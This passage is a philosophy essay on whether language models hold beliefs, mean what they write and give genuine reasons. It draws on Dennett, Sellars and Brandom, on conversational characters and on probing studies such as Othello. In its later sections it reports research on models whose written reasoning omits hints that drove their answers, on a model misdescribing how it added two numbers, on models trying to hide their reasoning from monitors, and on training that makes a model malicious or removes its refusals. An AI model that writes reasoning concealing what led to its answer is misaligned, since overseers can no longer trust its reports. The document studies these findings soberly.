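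David Chalmers avoids this dispute by arguing, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, that models have "quasi-beliefs", meaning roughly that we can interpret their behaviour as if they had beliefs. Dennett was willing to speak of "belief-analogues" in 1971 for the same reason. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), a blog post, objects that philosophers must eventually decide whether a model has a belief or only a quasi-belief. In Dennett's later work, though, that question is settled once the attributions predict well enough.

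### Dennett's counterfeit people

Some of Dennett's readers were therefore surprised when he published an essay in *The Atlantic* in 2023 denouncing AI systems that pass for human beings online. He called them "counterfeit people" and, in a passage that Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes, "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". He feared that they would destroy trust and persuade citizens to give up their freedom, and that, unlike nuclear bombs, they could reproduce. He wanted phones and computers to detect a hidden watermark in AI output, as photocopiers do with banknotes. He also wanted companies to be liable for any misuse of their products.

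One reader of Daily Nous, a philosophy site, wondered what Dennett could say to somebody who found it *useful* to treat these counterfeits as real. Another replied that Dennett had never held that every intentional system is a person. Schliesser (2023) makes the same distinction in *Counterfeit digital persons*. People and chess computers are both intentional systems, but much that is true of people, such as their having a certain moral and legal standing, need not be true of a chess computer. In "Conditions of Personhood" (1976), Dennett himself had required more of a person than of an intentional system, including language, a kind of self-consciousness and the ability to treat others as having minds.

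So Dennett could consistently hold that a chatbot has beliefs and that nobody should pass it off as human. But one sentence in the essay made this hard to see, because it equated treating a talking machine as a person with adopting the intentional stance.

The comparison with money raises a harder problem. A banknote that a forger prints on the mint's own press is still counterfeit because of who printed it. If a machine were a counterfeit person just because of who made it, Dennett would be guilty of the "origin chauvinism" he had condemned in 1994. The best interpretation is probably that a counterfeit person only appears to be accountable. Someone who breaks a promise to you can lose your trust, her job or a lawsuit. A program that its owner can copy or delete may have nothing comparable to lose, however sensibly it talks. This is close to Brandom's reason for denying that a parrot asserts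 anything, and the program could still have beliefs.

### Network, character or conversation?

While one copy of the model is looking into the shopkeeper's website, others may be writing love letters or pretending to be Charles Darwin. If something here has beliefs, we have to say what it is. Beckmann and Butlin review the main candidates:

| Candidate | What it is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
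| Network | The weights and the way they fit together | It behaves in incompatible ways in different conversations |
| Machine | The hardware that runs the network | One conversation can move between machines, and one machine can serve many conversations |
| Virtual instance | The network as it runs in one conversation | Its character can change halfway through |
| Thread | A whole conversation, even if the company switches to another network | The new network doesn't inherit the old one's inner states |
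| Character | A stable set of apparent beliefs, values and traits | It can appear and disappear within a conversation |

The British philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks no single partner is present throughout a conversation with a language model. Ten replies in the same conversation might come from ten data centres, and he holds that only the transcript connects them. He calls the impression of a single partner an illusion.

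Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, use Dennett's real patterns to answer him. They start with a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a rambling bard. Callum predicts the queen's outbursts by attributing beliefs and desires to her. Yet we needn't count four minds at the table, because we can explain everything with Roberta's and Callum's. That includes what happens when Roberta does something out of character and Callum stops the game to complain, which the queen's mind doesn't explain.

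Next, they consider Wilson, the volleyball that the castaway Chuck befriends in the film *Cast Away*. If Chuck's brother joined him on the island and each had to predict Wilson's next move from its supposed thoughts, the brothers would have no reason to agree. By contrast, two people who disagree about what a chatbot's character will do can give it a request and see who was right.

Keeling and Street conclude that the character in a conversation is plausibly a believer if Dennett's account of belief is correct. Unlike the queen, it has no player whose mind would explain it better, because the network has no coherent psychology of its own. They locate the character in the exchange between the user and the network, so the character can survive a change of hardware, much as the magician in the film *The Prestige* is twins who take turns living as one man.

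Their test has a different result for characters that the usual assistant is only playing. Beckmann and Butlin report that when the assistant plays the Harry Potter villain Voldemort, it still refuses harmful requests. The assistant's values, not Voldemort's, explain the refusal, so this Voldemort is like Roberta's queen. But researchers can train a model in the part so thoroughly that it stops refusing, and then no assistant remains whose values could explain its behavior.

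It is less clear that a character exists only in the exchange. Beckmann and Butlin point out that a network stores intermediate results for each token and uses them in later steps through a mechanism called attention. When the open model Llama 3 70B has read 100 tokens and is processing the next, it has 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to these stored results, each carrying 128 numbers. In one experiment, researchers asked Anthropic's model Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". An internal pattern for "rabbit" became active before Claude began the new line and influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. If another model took over after the line's opening words, "His hunger", it would have to compute its own stored results from the transcript and might end the line with "habit".

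Beckmann and Butlin also edited the stored results directly. They took a conversation in which a model had come to speak as a conscious being. When they asked the unedited model ten times who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then shifted part of its record of its own earlier replies towards the pattern typical of the usual assistant, and it called itself a language model all ten times. The transcript was the same in both cases, so it alone did not determine the character. Birch's claim that only the text connects one reply with the next therefore seems too strong.

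The number of characters may also be smaller than it looks. In a study that Beckmann and Butlin describe, researchers had three models play 275 roles, from librarian to ghost, and recorded the average internal activity for each. In one model, four dimensions accounted for 70% of the differences between roles. The most important dimension ran from roles like the usual assistant to fantastical ones. Other researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it became malicious in conversations unrelated to code, as if the training had selected a whole character.

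What a network represents as true can also change with its role. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave a model from Google yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, followed by either answer. They then trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which answers were true. To measure how well it separated them, they calculated

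margin = sum over the questions of [score of the true answer − score of the false answer].

The margin is positive when the model's activity marks the true answers as true, and negative when it marks them as false. It became negative when the researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it some examples. They therefore trained a new classifier that still identified the true answers on opposite day, and fed the model an old conversation in which a different model had discussed its own consciousness. During the conversation, the margin for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are conscious experiences) became negative, while the margin for basic science hardly changed. Science fiction presented as a story had a much weaker effect.

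Lampinen and colleagues say this is consistent with the model taking on a role. If so, the network doesn't have one set of beliefs about itself, but its characters share a great deal of ordinary knowledge, much as an actor playing Macbeth still knows where the stage ends.

An interpretivist should therefore attribute beliefs to a character that a network sustains in a conversation, as long as no deeper character explains its behaviour better. Beckmann and Butlin show that this leaves open how to count minds. If the assistant turns malicious halfway through, we can say that one mind has changed or that another has replaced it. Phineas Gage, a railway foreman, survived an iron rod through his head in 1848 and became so different that friends called him "no longer Gage", though we still think of him as the same man. The later character in a conversation likewise has access to what the earlier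 one stored. But we could also count every appearance of the malicious character, in any conversation, as the same mind. The shopkeeper who wants to know what *her* agent has found out needs to follow one conversation, while an engineer studying how the malicious character tends to behave should look at many. Dennett would probably have said that there is no further fact about which way of counting is correct.

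### A board inside the network

Sellars would also have asked whether the network's inner states picture the world, as his robot's tape pictured the field. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this in *Emergent World Representations* (2023) with Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and turn over each other's discs by trapping them in lines. They trained a small network on only the lists of moves from 20 million computer-generated games, without giving it the rules or any picture of a board. After training, 99.99% of the moves it suggested were legal.

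The network might have learned this from patterns in the lists alone. To find out, the researchers trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to work out from the first network's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. The probe got 1.7% of the squares wrong. A probe trained in the same way on an untrained network got roughly a quarter wrong.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers altered the network's internal activity until the probe's output showed a different colour on one square. They then checked whether the network suggested the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Over 1,000 cases, it averaged 2.68 errors against that board before the change and 0.12 after it. The method worked even for positions that no legal game could reach, which the network cannot have memorised. So the network had something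 like an internal board and used it to choose moves, as Sellars's robot used the figure after M to stop at the shed.

The researcher Neel Nanda and his colleagues later found that the network recorded squares as "mine" or "theirs" rather than black or white. Once they looked for this, a much simpler probe worked. This supports Sellars's view that a picture depends on how the system uses it. The network has to move for Black and White in turn, and the legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is.

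Later work showed that a network can predict well even if its picture of the world is poor. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, and it gave almost perfect directions. But the map implied by those directions contained streets that do not exist, and when the researchers closed 1% of the streets, forcing detours, only about two thirds of the network's routes were still valid.

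In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and another group trained a network on the orbits of simulated planets. It predicted their positions well. When they then trained it to predict the forces between the planets, its answers fitted a different, nonsensical formula for each sample instead of Newton's law of gravitation. They also returned to Othello and found that networks tended to treat different boards as alike if they allowed the same next moves.

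These results show that a network may picture only as much of its subject as its task requires. That doesn't disqualify it as a representer, since Sellars's robot also printed the same mark for a red shed and a green one. But it is a reason to test an agent on detours before crediting it with beliefs about the streets.

The experiments also show that the Othello network differs from the table machine, which had a separate entry for every possible conversation. The network uses its record of a square to choose moves in many positions, including some that were new to it. It therefore meets the requirement that some inner states play the same role in many different situations.

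### Whether the words mean anything

Evidence that a model pictures the squares of an Othello board does little to show that an agent pictures the shopkeeper's certificate. Picturing also falls short of signifying, Sellars's term for having meaning. When the agent writes "The certificate expired on Tuesday", it may only be producing marks to which the shopkeeper gives a meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that this is so. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a small flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". It turns out to be a cricket bat. Most people would say that she has said something false, even though her words are true on the other meaning, because she intended to talk about an animal. The argument is:

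1. Words have a definite meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions.
2. Language models can't have such intentions.
3. Therefore, what they write has no meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think we give the model's text an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. We might do the same if an ant happened to trace a sentence in the sand. They accept that we can gain knowledge this way.

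They don't require the speaker to think about her intentions. On their account, an implicit intention is a connection from an inner representation to what the speaker does. This makes premise 2 partly a claim about what goes on inside models, and some of their evidence for it is doubtful. They say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether it refers to the animal or the cricket bat, but this is true only of the first step. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains that a transformer, the kind of network behind current models, replaces each word's initial vector with one that reflects the words around it, so it can represent the two bats differently. The internal "rabbit" pattern, which formed before the model wrote the line and helped to produce it, also looks much like an implicit intention, though perhaps only an intention to use a word.

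Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a better argument that doesn't depend on such details. If a community's language had exactly the same sentences as English, in the same proportions, but with completely different meanings, a model trained on their texts would end up with the same weights as one trained on ours. So a model's weights alone can't determine what its words mean.

This is a strong objection to anyone who thinks meaning is entirely inside the network. It is weaker for a model trained on pictures as well as text, because the other community would put different captions on the same photographs, which would change the weights. It also does not refute people who think meaning depends partly on history. In Putnam's example, someone on an imaginary planet could have a brain just like ours and still mean something different by "water".

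Grindrod relies on history of this kind. He doubts that language models have thoughts that are about anything, but argues that their words can have meaning anyway. He thinks we should apply theories of what makes language meaningful rather than theories of what makes thoughts meaningful. On one such theory, from the British philosopher Gareth Evans, some people keep a name in use because they know its bearer, while others pick it up from them and can use it without knowing the bearer. A model could be a user of the second kind. Another is Millikan's theory, on which words have functions because of what earlier uses of them achieved.

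In reply to this sort of view, Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't using it to talk about the emperor. The example shows that an intention can break a word's link with its earlier use, but it is less clear that an intention is needed to keep the link. Even if Grindrod is right, his conclusion is about the model's sentences, not its thoughts. The certificate sentence could be about a certificate because of what the words mean in English, even if the agent had no thoughts of its own.

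Inferentialists, who follow Sellars and Brandom in explaining a word's meaning by its role in reasoning, can defend a bolder view. In *Sapience without Sentience*, the philosopher Ryan Simonelli argues that to have a concept is to master the inferential role of a word, and that a model could in principle do this through training on text alone. On this view, a model that mastered the role of "red" would understand the word without having seen anything red. It could infer, for instance, that something scarlet is red and that something red all over is not green.

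Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a pattern of inference has no meaning by itself. A model may follow the rules for "and", but so does an electrical circuit whose output is on only when both its inputs are on, and the circuit isn't talking about anything. The thermostat raised a similar problem, since it could equally well have been controlling a water tank, and the same answer can be given here. A pattern that includes "and", "certificate", "Tuesday" and thousands of other words fits far fewer subjects than "and" alone does, though it might still fit more than one, as the imaginary community shows.

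Sellars himself would also have required moves from the world to words and from words to action. The text-only chatbots of 2022 made neither kind, unless we count reading and writing messages. The shopkeeper's agent makes both when it reads the expiry date from the certificate, infers that card payments are failing because the certificate has expired, and installs a new one. If we compare the roles words play, as Sellars did, the agent's word "certificate" is close to ours. Its word "lemon" may still be fairly different from ours if it has only seen photographs of lemons, but Sellars allowed for degrees of similarity.

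### The reasons a model writes down

Models also give reasons when their claims are challenged. If the shopkeeper asks the agent how it knows that the certificate was to blame, it can tell her that payments started working again when it installed a new one. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. They seem to have entered the space of reasons, but a model could have learned to write good reasons without basing its answers or actions on them.

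Researchers at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now out of date, but the study shows that a well-argued answer can leave out what led the model to it.

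Another Anthropic team looked inside a model as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. It had apparently learned to add by a different method from the one it had learned to describe.

People also give reasons that don't describe how they reached their answers. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were in fact identical. The shoppers tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but they explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and nearly all of them denied that position had influenced it. Nobody concludes that the shoppers were outside the space of reasons. For Sellars, to give a reason is mainly to justify what one has said,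 and carrying the one justifies the answer 95, however the model reached it.

Still, a person whose reasons never affected her actions would not be answerable for much. If the shopkeeper proved the certificate had been valid all week, the agent should withdraw its diagnosis and start looking again. The general "sentence" about thunder on the tape of Sellars's robot raised the same issue.

The answer probably depends on the task. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) distinguished reasoning that a model writes to justify an answer it could have reached anyway from reasoning it needs to reach the answer. They found that models had much more trouble hiding what they were doing when a task was hard enough to require written steps. An agent that works for hours also depends on its notes, as Sellars's robot depended on its tape. We can test whether its reasons matter by changing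 a note halfway through, for example by moving the certificate's expiry date to next year, and checking whether the agent changes its decision.
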